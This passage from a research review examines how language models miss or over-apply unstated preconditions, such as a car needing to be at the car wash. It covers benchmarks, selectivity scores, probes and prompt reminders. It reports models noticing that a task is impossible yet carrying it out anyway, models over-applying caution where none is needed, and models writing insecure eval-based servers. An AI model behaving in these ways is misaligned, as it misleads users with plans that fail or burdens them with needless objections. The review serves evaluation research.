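It is also hard to say how much more the distance matters than the errand. Changing the distance to 100 kilometres moved the score 4 to 38 times as much as changing the errand to buying a coffee. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 19. The researchers therefore conclude only that distance generally matters more.

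Some preconditions had a stronger effect. In one set of questions, the cheaper of two venues could not provide the service, and five of six models chose the workable option at every price. In another, the user had to get a large purchase home, and four of six models chose the workable option at every distance. Here too, though, the scores still broadly followed those of a control question.

### Which preconditions models miss

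To see how common such errors are, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 questions about everyday decisions. In 142 of them, an unstated precondition rules out the obvious answer. The researchers asked each of 14 models every question ten times.

| What the obvious answer overlooks | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Something has to be there | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
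| The method can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| The plan starts from something broken or invalid | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| A step or time limit gets in the way | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

The car-wash type was by far the hardest, with accuracy ranging from 29 percent for Llama 4 Scout to 91 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may be because the other obstacles are properties of something in the plan, such as the weight of the sofa or the state of the tyre. Walking does get the person to the car wash, but it leaves the car behind.

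Models were also more accurate when the misleading detail was weaker. Nineteen scenarios had versions with a strong, medium or weak detail, such as a car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or 2 miles away. Average accuracy was 70 percent with the strong detail, 76 percent with the medium one and 84 percent with the weak one. This is consistent with models weighing the precondition against the detail, as the distance scores suggest.

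The benchmark also includes rewritten questions in which the precondition no longer applies. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these. Llama 4 Scout fell from 81 to 52 percent, which suggests that many of its correct answers came from a general preference for the cautious option.

But the rewrites changed the questions too much to show this reliably. When the researchers later audited 100 rewrites, the length differed from the original by ten words on average. Only four met the researchers' two standards for a minimal change, a difference of at most two words and a character similarity of at least 80 percent. Scoring was also a weakness, because a language model graded the answers, and two human graders agreed with it less often on the rewrites (75 and 87 percent of the time) than on the other questions.

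### Pairs that differ in one fact

Li, Zhang and colleagues then built a stricter test, CORE-100, which has 100 scenarios. Each scenario has two almost identical versions, one where the precondition holds and one where it does not. One pair replaces a couch with a lamp, which, unlike a couch, a person can carry a short distance on foot.

Every pair had to meet the standards that most of the earlier rewrites had failed. The average difference in length between the two versions in a pair was a quarter of a word. At least four of the five people who rated each version had to prefer the same action, and the preferred action had to differ between the two versions. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

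The researchers started with 141 candidates. The car-wash scenario from the earlier benchmark was one of 15 that failed these checks even after a rewrite, so it is not in the final set. They dropped others because the precondition was debatable, since many jewellers, for example, do replace watch batteries.

Ten models answered each version seven times by choosing between two options, so a simple program could score the answers. This avoided relying on a language model grader, whose scores could depend on its grading guide. When the guide stated the precondition, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the precondition no longer applied. With a neutral guide, it agreed with the program on all 480 sampled answers.

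#### Selectivity

A pair makes it possible to measure how much the precondition changes a model's behaviour. Let pA be how often the model makes the precondition-respecting choice when the precondition holds, such as using a vehicle for the couch. Let pR be how often it makes the same choice when the precondition does not hold, such as using a vehicle for the lamp. Selectivity is the difference:

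S = pA − pR

A model that always picks the vehicle has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is 0, even though it gets every couch question right. A model that always ignores the weight also scores 0. Only a model that always picks the vehicle for the couch and never for the lamp scores 1.

It is also useful to have a score that reads like ordinary accuracy. The model is right with probability pA in the first version and 1 − pR in the second, so its average accuracy is:

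(pA + 1 − pR)/2 = (1 + S)/2

Claude Opus 4.6 always made the right choice when the precondition held, so pA = 1.00. It made the same choice 18 percent of the time when the precondition did not hold, so pR = 0.18. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced score is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. It would have scored 100 percent on a test that included only questions where the precondition held.

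| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 90.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 82.6% |
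| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 70.5% |

The human raters had a pA of 0.97 and a pR of 0.10, which gives a selectivity of 0.87 and a balanced score of about 93 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well. The human figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the pairs and discarded pairs that people disagreed on.

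Ordinary accuracy overstated the performance of all ten models. The amount by which it does so is:

pA − (1 + S)/2 = (pA + pR − 1)/2

This is positive whenever pR is greater than 1 − pA, meaning that a model over-applies preconditions more often than it misses them. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first on ordinary accuracy to fourth on the balanced score, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. With only 100 pairs, though, the small differences near the top may not mean much.

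### Two kinds of error

Based on each model's most common answer to each question, Claude Opus 4.6 missed none of the 100 preconditions but applied 19 where they did not hold. GPT-5.4 missed 8 and wrongly applied 29. Llama 4 Scout missed 19 and wrongly applied 39, and in another case it got both versions wrong.

The models missed the precondition most often in the car-wash type, where something has to be at the destination. On average, they chose correctly 73 percent of the time in those 16 scenarios, compared with 92 percent or more for every other type. GPT-5.4 was right 47 percent of the time on the car-wash type and always right on the others. One question asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose to drive only 46 percent of the time on average. Over-application was about equally common in all five types.

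The balanced score treats the two errors as equally bad, but their consequences differ. Driving a lamp across town still gets it there, but someone who walks to the tyre shop can't get new tyres. A user who cares mainly about avoiding plans that fail might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1, despite their balanced scores. But over-application matters as much as a miss when judging whether models use what they know, because it shows that a correct choice may not depend on the precondition.

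The test also affects which error a model makes more often. On the earlier benchmark, GPT-OSS 120B was right 71 percent of the time when the precondition held and 87 percent when it did not, so it seemed to apply preconditions too rarely. On the new pairs, the figures were 87 and 76 percent, so it seemed to apply them too often. The questions, answer format and scoring all changed between the two tests, so it is unclear which change caused the reversal.

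### Do the models know the precondition?

Missing a precondition is an application failure only if the model has encoded that precondition. A frontier model very likely knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but researchers need to test whether it knows less familiar preconditions.

The pairs provide some evidence of what a model knows. A model that chooses a vehicle for the couch and walks with the lamp must know something about the difference, because nothing else in the question changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro switched its answer this way for 88 of the 100 pairs. For the other 12, the result doesn't show what it knew. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not ask about each precondition separately, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked about individual facts before testing whether models could use them.

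#### Asking without the task

Wu and colleagues came closer to doing this with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 tasks that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol station. The tasks contain about six numbers on average, which can lead the model to calculate a cost or plan a schedule. Models pointed out the problem less often when a task contained more numbers.

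Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, identifying the problem and declining to go along with it in 55 percent of tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 46 percent. These figures are a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues repeatedly revised the tasks and selected versions on which strong models failed.

Wu and colleagues asked four models follow-up questions that left out the task, only for cases where a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway. More than 90 percent of the answers were satisfactory. The researchers conclude that the task had suppressed knowledge the models already had.

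That is true of the cases Wu and colleagues tested, but the models had already shown they knew about the problem by noticing it the first time. Cases where a model never mentioned the problem would be more informative. DeepSeek R1 noticed the problem and complied in 16 percent of tasks, while in about 60 percent it went ahead without a sound objection. They did not ask the follow-up question about this second group.

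The follow-up was also easy to pass. It stated why the task was impossible, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would do well. Mixing in false statements, such as that a slotted spoon can hold water, would show whether the models could tell true statements from false ones.

Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 went along with the task 86 percent of the time after recognizing the problem. That figure leaves out every case where it recognized the problem and correctly refused. Including those cases lowers it to about 60 percent, which is still high and is good evidence that noticing a problem often does not change what a model does.

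#### Reading the precondition from activations

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for the precondition inside two open models, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, using 100 scenarios from the earlier benchmark. They call these scenarios CORE100, which is a different set from the CORE-100 validated pairs.

They trained a probe to tell, from the activations at a prompt's last token, whether the prompt was the version where the precondition holds or the one where it doesn't. Guessing would be right half the time. The best probe was right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3 14B and 88.0 percent for GPT-OSS 20B, and both probes recognized the two versions about equally well. They conclude that the models know the precondition and fail to use it.

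The probe shows something more limited, because it only has to separate two versions of a prompt. If one version is about washing a car and the other is about buying a gift card, a model's activations will differ because the words differ, whether or not the model knows that washing a car requires the car to be there.

Li, Krishnan and Padman did prevent the simplest form of this. They kept all versions of a scenario together when they split the data into training and test sets, so the probe could not learn that "gift card" means no precondition and then be tested on the same gift card. It had to rely on something the scenarios had in common.

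But the probes could have been detecting the style of the rewriting. If they used the earlier benchmark's rewrites, as seems likely, most of the pairs differed in much more than the precondition. The rewrites may tend to be shorter or longer, or to use particular kinds of phrases. The probe on GPT-OSS 20B was already right 82 percent of the time at layer 2, which would be early for a judgement about whether a plan can work, but not for picking up a difference in wording.

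Two controls would help. One is a classifier given only the length and words of the prompt, which would show how much of the accuracy can be achieved without any knowledge. The other is to repeat the test on the validated pairs, where the probe would have to distinguish, for example, a couch from a lamp or a car wash from a similar errand, with few other differences between the prompts.

The probe's score also correlated only weakly with the models' preference for the right answer (0.13 for Qwen3 14B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS 20B). Li, Krishnan and Padman take this as a sign that the knowledge does not affect the decision. But a weak correlation would also be expected if the probe detects wording instead of the precondition.

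#### Copying activations from a clearer prompt

Li, Krishnan and Padman also used activation patching, which tests whether an internal state affects the answer. They ran the model on each prompt with an added sentence stating the precondition, and saved the activation at the last token in the layer where the probe had worked best. Then they copied that activation into a run on the original prompt. They again looked at the difference in log probability between the right answer and the tempting one, and measured how much the patch changed it.

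| Model | Prompt that received the activation | Preference before | Preference after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Precondition holds | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3 14B | Precondition does not hold | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Precondition holds | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Precondition does not hold | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

In Qwen3 14B, the copied activation multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 590 when the precondition held. When the precondition did not hold, the activation reduced the odds of the right answer by a little more than half. In GPT-OSS 20B, the activation had almost no effect in either case. Li, Krishnan and Padman call the first result a repair and the second a textbook case of knowledge that the model does not use.

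The Qwen3 result shows that information at that point in the model can strongly affect the decision. But the activation came from a prompt that stated the precondition, so the result doesn't show that the model had the precondition available when it read the original prompt. Biran and colleagues avoided this problem by copying an activation from the model's own failed attempt.

The activation might also have carried the answer, such as "drive", instead of the precondition. The second row of the table is evidence against this, since an activation that carried only "drive" should have made the answers much worse where walking was right. Copying activations from unrelated scenarios would test this more directly. Li, Krishnan and Padman mention such a control but report no results for it.

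"Repair" is also too strong a word. The test included all 100 scenarios, and Qwen3 14B already favoured the right answer on average before the change. The average shift does not show how many wrong answers became right.

The null result for GPT-OSS 20B is even harder to interpret. This model was right 94 percent of the time when the prompt stated the precondition and 69 percent when a neutral sentence took its place, so the information affects its decisions somehow. The researchers changed only one layer at one token, and they acknowledge that changing several layers might have worked.

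The measurement may also work poorly for this model. When the precondition did not hold, GPT-OSS 20B gave the right answer in 87 percent of its written replies, yet its immediate preference for that answer was close to zero. The model may arrive at its answer while writing, in which case the last token of the prompt is too early to measure its preference.

### Newer models and a famous question

The original question has become less useful as a test. In the IBM article, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says it no longer works because it spread on Reddit and models learned it. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, all recommended driving and explained that the car has to be at the car wash. Claude Fable 5 also called the question a "classic trick question".

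Each of the four newer models answered only once, and Wunderlich's repeated runs showed how misleading one answer can be. The models could also have succeeded because they were familiar with the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time in all 16 validated car-wash-type scenarios, most of which are presumably much less famous, so some earlier models had already done more than memorize one question. But both still applied preconditions in cases where those preconditions did not hold, and nobody appears to have published paired results for the four newer models or for any released since July 2026.

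## Whether reminders improve judgement or only make models more cautious

If a model knows that the car has to be at the car wash but still recommends walking, the obvious remedy is to remind it. The first results with reminders looked very good. In the March 2026 version of *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues reported that a slight hint raised the average accuracy of 14 models from 59.2 to 74.5 percent. A question counted as correct only if all ten answers to it were right. The hint drew attention to the object that has to be present, for example by stressing "my car", without stating the precondition. The researchers concluded that the models had the knowledge and only needed help to use it.

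However, the 15-point gain compares averages from different sets of questions. Every score with the hint is a multiple of 1/37, so there were apparently 37 hinted questions. The scores without the hint are too finely spaced to come from fewer than about 250 questions. On the benchmark's 142 basic questions with a precondition, the models averaged 69.2 percent without a hint. Against that average, the gain would be about 5 points, although those questions do not match the hinted ones either.

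### One question, many runs

Jo reported a much larger effect on the car-wash question itself. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash 100 metres away, and ran each set of instructions 20 times.

| Instructions | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| The role, plus a template (situation, task, action, result) | 17 of 20 |
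| The role, the template and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus background about a recent road trip | 20 of 20 |

The difference between 17 and 6 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The exact rates are still uncertain after 20 runs, and 17 successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. More runs would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show whether the template helps with other questions.

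In the template's "task" line, Claude wrote mainly about the car in all 17 successes, such as getting it to the car wash, and mainly about the person in the three failures. Writing down the real goal may have led the model to the right answer, much as writing out an intermediate fact helps with two-step questions. But Jo did not test an errand that someone can do on foot, so a template that made Claude recommend driving for every errand would have got the same score.

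After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Without the template, Claude corrected itself 95 to 100 percent of the time, so it could evidently apply the precondition once a question pointed to it. With the template, it corrected two of its four wrong answers. Jo suggests that a wrong answer is harder to correct when the model has just written an argument for it, but four cases are too few to tell.

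The template did much worse in a real product. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the same four steps into the prompt of an interview-coaching app, which had grown to more than 60 lines. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, recommended driving in none of 20 runs for one user profile and in 6 of 20 for another. With the original prompt of about ten lines, it recommended driving in all 20 runs and then in all 100 runs of a larger check.

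Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may make the model answer before it has worked through the template. In one reply the model began with "Short answer: Walk.", then filled in the template, wrote that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving.

That reply came from a separate manual test and does not seem typical. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model wasn't following a hasty answer with correct reasoning. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned it, but only two of those counted as recommending driving. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, and either instruction could have caused the failures.

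The perfect score with the short prompt is also hard to interpret, because Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the template. The newer model might have recommended driving even without it.

### What to compare a reminder with

To find out whether a reminder improves a model's judgement, researchers have to test the model both where the precondition holds and where it doesn't. Suppose a model chooses to drive 60 percent of the time when the errand is washing the car and 10 percent of the time when it is buying a gift card. After a reminder, the figures are 90 and 40 percent. Accuracy on the car-wash question has risen by 30 points, but only because the model is more inclined to drive on either errand, so its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, is still 50 points.

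With an irrelevant addition of matching length as a control, there are four conditions:

| Errand | With the precondition stated | With an irrelevant addition |
|---|---|---|
| Washing the car | "A car must be there to be washed." | "The car wash has a blue front door." |
| Buying a gift card | "A car must be there to be washed." | "The car wash has a blue front door." |

A model that uses the precondition well should drive more often in the top left condition and keep walking in the bottom left one. Since selectivity is pA − pR, the effect of the reminder on it is:

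ΔS = (pA with reminder − pA with irrelevant addition) − (pR with reminder − pR with irrelevant addition)

In their September 2026 revision, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the top row by adding matched clauses to 97 of their validated scenarios, but only in the version where the precondition holds. Their results can show whether the content of a reminder matters, but not whether the reminder would also push models towards the cautious choice when caution is unnecessary.

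### Stating the precondition

The table shows how often each model made the right choice when the precondition held.

| Model | Nothing added | Irrelevant clause | Precondition stated | Gain over irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 80.6% | 96.7% | 16 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.4% | 86.0% | 98.4% | 12 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.1% | 87.9% | 98.6% | 11 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 90.4% | 97.0% | 7 points |
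| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 94.6% | 100% | 5 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 97.6% | 100% | 2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 93.4% | 95.0% | 2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 98.9% | 100% | 1 point |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 99.3% | 100% | 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | −1 point |

The irrelevant clauses changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so the gains came from the reminders' content. The gains were largest for the models that missed the most preconditions, and most of the others had little room to improve. Llama 4 Scout's error rate fell from 19.4 percent with the irrelevant clause to 3.3 percent with the precondition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, because it still made the wrong choice 5 percent of the time when the question included the precondition.

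These results show that models usually act on a precondition when the prompt states it. They are weaker evidence of whether the models already knew it, because a model that didn't know how much couches weigh could still infer the answer once told that the couch is far too heavy to carry.

Li, Krishnan and Padman made a similar comparison on 100 scenarios from the earlier benchmark, using full sentences instead of clauses. Models scored 2 to 29 points higher with a sentence stating the precondition than with an irrelevant one. Llama 4 Scout again gained the most.

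But the irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy was 83.1 percent with nothing added, 75.8 percent with the irrelevant sentence and 93.4 percent with the precondition. About two-fifths of the measured gain from the irrelevant sentence to the precondition was therefore due to the irrelevant sentence making models less accurate. Llama 4 Scout, for example, had a measured gain of 29 points, but it scored only 13 points higher with the precondition than with nothing added. The other 16 points were its loss from the irrelevant sentence.

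They also tested six models on what they call a hint ladder, which starts with the original question and adds stronger and stronger hints until the last one almost states the precondition. They compared each hint with three control additions. Accuracy rose with each step for all six models, while accuracy with the controls stayed within 4 points of that on the original question. In the models that tend to over-apply preconditions, the second-weakest hint was enough to raise accuracy more than 10 points above every control. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.4 needed the next stronger hint.

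The ladder is good evidence that more specific hints help more, and that length does not explain the difference. But the controls had surprisingly little effect here, given that a single irrelevant sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 10 points in the other test. The ladder also covered only cases where the precondition holds, so models becoming more cautious in general could still explain some of the improvement.

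### Telling the model to think or check

People who write instructions for a chat assistant do not know which precondition a user will leave out, so a general instruction would be more useful than one that names the precondition. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested three general instructions on both versions of their 100 validated scenarios. The first told the model to think step by step, the second to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. They planned these comparisons in advance, for four models.

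| Change in selectivity | Think step by step | List the preconditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Half of the twelve changes were negative. With this many comparisons, one or two can look significant by chance, so the researchers used a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. Only DeepSeek R1's improvement when it broke down the goal stayed below the usual threshold of 0.05 (0.0032 × 12 = 0.038). The model missed fewer preconditions, by 3.3 points, and over-applied them slightly less often.

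Listing the preconditions raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 0.4 points on questions where they held, but made it over-apply them 4.9 points more often. The instruction would have seemed harmless on a benchmark with only the first kind of question.

A fourth instruction hurt performance much more. It told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable and to ask whether its answer would still achieve the goal. The researchers kept it out of the planned comparisons because it describes the difference between the two versions. DeepSeek R1 over-applied preconditions 31 points more often with this instruction, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy hardly changed where the precondition held.

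These results don't rule out a modest benefit from general instructions. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval for listing preconditions runs from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.10. DeepSeek R1 already generates reasoning before it answers. The researchers tried only one wording of each instruction and did not include Llama 4 Scout, the model that had gained most from a stated precondition.

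### A higher total with more missed preconditions

On the earlier benchmark, Llama 4 Scout did get the instruction to list preconditions, and it seemed to work. In the March version, Li, Zhang and colleagues presented this as a promising remedy because it raised the model's average accuracy over all 500 questions from 70.3 to 79.3 percent. Under the stricter rule that all ten answers must be right, the score rose from 51.2 to 57.8 percent.

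The revision splits the stricter score by type of question. Converting the percentages to numbers of questions shows where the gain came from:

| Type of question | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition holds | 142 | 95 | 81 | −14 |
| Precondition does not hold | 141 | 40 | 82 | +42 |
| All others | 217 | 121 | 126 | +5 |
| Total | 500 | 256 | 289 | +33 |

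The instruction was supposed to help the model notice preconditions, but the model did worse on the questions that test this. Its total score rose because it made far fewer errors on questions where no precondition applied.

Li, Zhang and colleagues rightly use this case to show how a total can mislead, but the instruction was not entirely harmful. Llama had been answering many questions as if a precondition applied when none did, and listing the conditions seems to have made it less cautious. The average of the two percentages rose from about 48 to 58. If the benchmark's pairs had been closely matched, this would have looked like better judgement overall, despite more missed preconditions. But the rewritten questions differed from the originals in many other ways, so it is hard to know what the model was responding to.

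GPT-5.4 improved on both types, from 71.8 to 82.4 percent where the precondition held and from 58.9 to 70.9 percent where it did not. On the validated pairs, however, the same model became slightly less selective with the instruction. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ.

### Reports of large harms

Li, Krishnan and Padman were far more pessimistic about prompts. They gave ten models four instructions of the same kinds: to think step by step, to list preconditions, to break down the goal, and to imagine that the key resource was missing. On average, each instruction raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points when the precondition held and lowered it by 42 to 48 points when it did not. None of the 40 combinations of model and instruction raised accuracy when the precondition held without lowering it when the precondition did not hold.

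Their explanation is that the instructions make a model mention the precondition whether or not it applies, and that the model then chooses the cautious option. They counted 84 to 96 percent of replies as mentioning the precondition with the instructions, compared with 30 to 50 percent without them. But a reply counted if it shared at least two content words with a statement of the precondition. A reply about buying a gift card at a car wash could easily be counted because it contained "car" and "wash", even if it didn't state that a car has to be there.

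They found the same pattern when they gave four models a budget for thinking. At the smallest budget, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 89 percent of the time when the precondition held and 4 percent of the time when it did not, down from 60 percent without thinking. Larger budgets made almost no difference.

The results on the validated pairs are very different from these results, which imply that asking a model to think makes its everyday advice much worse whenever there is no hidden catch. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost where the precondition did not hold.

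| Model | Step by step, earlier benchmark | Step by step, validated pairs | List preconditions, earlier benchmark | List preconditions, validated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 | 1.3 | 35.1 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9 | 1.3 | 53.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63.7 | −0.5 | 54.4 | −1.3 |

Different questions could explain part of the gap, but the reported drops in accuracy also conflict with results on the earlier benchmark. In the split scores above, Llama 4 Scout answered 58 percent of the questions without a precondition correctly in all ten attempts when told to list preconditions, so its average accuracy on them was at least 58 percent. According to Li, Krishnan and Padman, the same kind of instruction lowered the model's accuracy to about 17 percent on scenarios from the same benchmark. The instructions may have been worded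 differently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

DeepSeek R1's results in the thinking test are even stranger. The model always thinks and its developer offers no way to set a budget, so the setting had no effect on it, as Li, Krishnan and Padman note. It should therefore have done about as well as in the original test, but its accuracy where the precondition did not hold was 17 to 20 percent, down from 76 percent. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 also include an impossible accuracy of −2 percent, so at least one published figure is wrong.

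### A grader that enforces the precondition

The grading may explain these results. A language model, Qwen3 32B, graded every reply in the study using the instructions written for the earlier benchmark. Those instructions state what each question tests, including the precondition. For the rewritten questions, the grader was supposed to receive a note that the precondition had been removed.

In the later revision of *The Model Says Walk*, on which all three of these researchers also worked, Li, Zhang and colleagues audited GPT-5.4 as a grader that saw the original precondition instead. GPT-5.4 made no errors on 360 answers where the precondition held, but marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong where the precondition did not hold.

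A grader with this fault would make any model appear to apply preconditions everywhere, which is what Li, Krishnan and Padman reported. Much of the harm they attributed to prompts and thinking was therefore likely a grading error. This is an inference from the published figures. The audit used a different grader on different questions, and neither paper shows which description of the precondition the grader was given in the prompting and thinking tests. Regrading the saved replies with neutral instructions would show whether the inference is correct.

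The inference casts doubt on their claims that every prompt mainly increases caution and that thinking makes models over-apply preconditions. It does not cast the same doubt on the hint ladder or the gains from stating the precondition, because those results came from cases where the precondition held, and the audited grader made no errors in such cases. The accuracy scores without any prompt are probably more reliable too, since they are close to the same models' scores on the full benchmark. However, human graders agreed with Qwen3 32B less often on the rewritten questions than on the others.

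Some instructions make models over-apply preconditions. One test told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the key resource was missing. A program scored the answers, so a faulty grader cannot explain the 31-point rise.

### Warning a model that a task may be impossible

Wu and colleagues tested reminders on their SaliTrap tasks, which cannot be done as described. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel whose outlet must stay open, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. They tried three follow-ups on four models, using cases where the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway.

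1. **A soft hint:** They repeated the task with a note that it might contain an impossible premise, and told the model to say first whether the premise was realistic.
2. **A disclosure:** They repeated the task and said that it was a deliberate trap with an impossible premise. The model had to identify the premise, explain why it could not hold, and not carry out the task.
3. **A knowledge question:** They left out the task and asked only whether a statement of the underlying problem was true, such as that a funnel with an open outlet cannot hold sand.

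The second column below shows how many of the 1,145 tasks produced such a case. The next three show how often each follow-up led to a satisfactory answer.

| Model | Noticed but complied | Soft hint | Disclosure | Knowledge question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 44.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 42.4% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.1% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |

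In all of these cases, the model had failed the original task. Multiplying the second column by the last therefore gives the share of all tasks where the model failed the task but answered the knowledge question correctly. That share is about 42 percent for GLM-5.1, 38 percent for Kimi-K2, 15 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 12 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

These are minimum figures, because they leave out tasks where a model missed the problem but may have known the relevant fact. Wu and colleagues did not ask the knowledge question about tasks that a model handled well, so nobody can calculate how often a model that passes the question fails the task.

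The disclosure reveals most of the answer, because it states that the task is impossible and tells the model not to attempt it. The model still has to identify the faulty premise, but in these cases it had already done so once. The soft hint reveals less, and Claude Opus 4.6 responded to it much less often than the other models did. In about 40 percent of its cases, Claude did not give a satisfactory answer even when warned about a problem it had identified before.

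Wu and colleagues also did not report repeating the original task without a hint. Some of the replies might have improved on a second attempt anyway, as might the answers to questions that a model had failed three times before Yan and colleagues added facts. When Wu and colleagues reran the benchmark for two models, the overall scores changed by only about a point, but scores on some tasks could still have risen while others fell.

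They then tried three general instructions on all 1,145 tasks, again with two models. The first two result columns show how often the model identified the problem and declined to go along with the task. The last two show how often it carried out the task without objecting.

| Instruction | GLM-5.1: declined | DeepSeek V4 Pro: declined | GLM-5.1: no objection | DeepSeek V4 Pro: no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
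| None | 25.9% | 13.4% | 27.1% | 43.0% |
| Check that the tools and conditions can do the job | 57.4% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| First give a verdict on whether the task is feasible | 43.8% | 32.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Warning that the premise may be impossible | 47.8% | 34.7% | 5.1% | 12.2% |

All three instructions helped, and with them GLM-5.1 almost always raised some objection. But it still failed more than two-fifths of the tasks with the best instruction. Making a model raise a problem was much easier than making it act on the problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that the instruction requiring a verdict worked least well because models sometimes gave one as a formality and then ignored it.

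The results for GLM-5.1 are hard to reconcile. The soft hint corrected 98.8 percent of the cases where the model had noticed the problem but complied, and these cases made up 44 percent of the benchmark. If the hint had done no harm elsewhere, it would have raised the share of tasks the model handled well from 27 to about 70 percent. With the general instructions, which resemble the hint, that share was only 44 to 57 percent. Small differences in wording may have a large effect, or the scoring may have differed between the two experiments.

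The larger problem is that every SaliTrap task is impossible, so a model that looked for a fatal flaw in every request would do well here but could be very annoying to use. Testing for this would require matching tasks that can be done, such as carrying water in a ladle instead of a slotted spoon, with the same distances and prices. A useful warning would make the model object when the task uses the spoon but still plan the trips when it uses the ladle.

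## Reminders in programming and agent tasks

Programming tasks can test reminders more fairly than SaliTrap's impossible tasks, because researchers can run the program and check whether it works and whether an attacker can break it. Missing a fact also has real consequences. For example, a model may know that a web server should never run code sent by strangers and still write a server that does.

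### Testing function and security separately

*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on writing backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and answer requests. Its 392 tasks paired each of 28 applications, such as a forum or a shopping cart, with each of 14 programming frameworks. The basic prompt described the application but didn't mention security.

One application is a calculator that receives a sum as text, such as "3 + 4 - 2", and returns the result. The easiest solution is `eval`, which runs text as code. It gives the right answer, but it also runs any code an attacker sends.

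The researchers first ran functional tests, which send ordinary requests and check the replies. Then they attacked the programs with exploits that security experts had written for each application. A program counts as correct if it passes all the functional tests, and as correct and secure if it also withstands every exploit. The experts may have missed some holes, so the security score is an upper limit.

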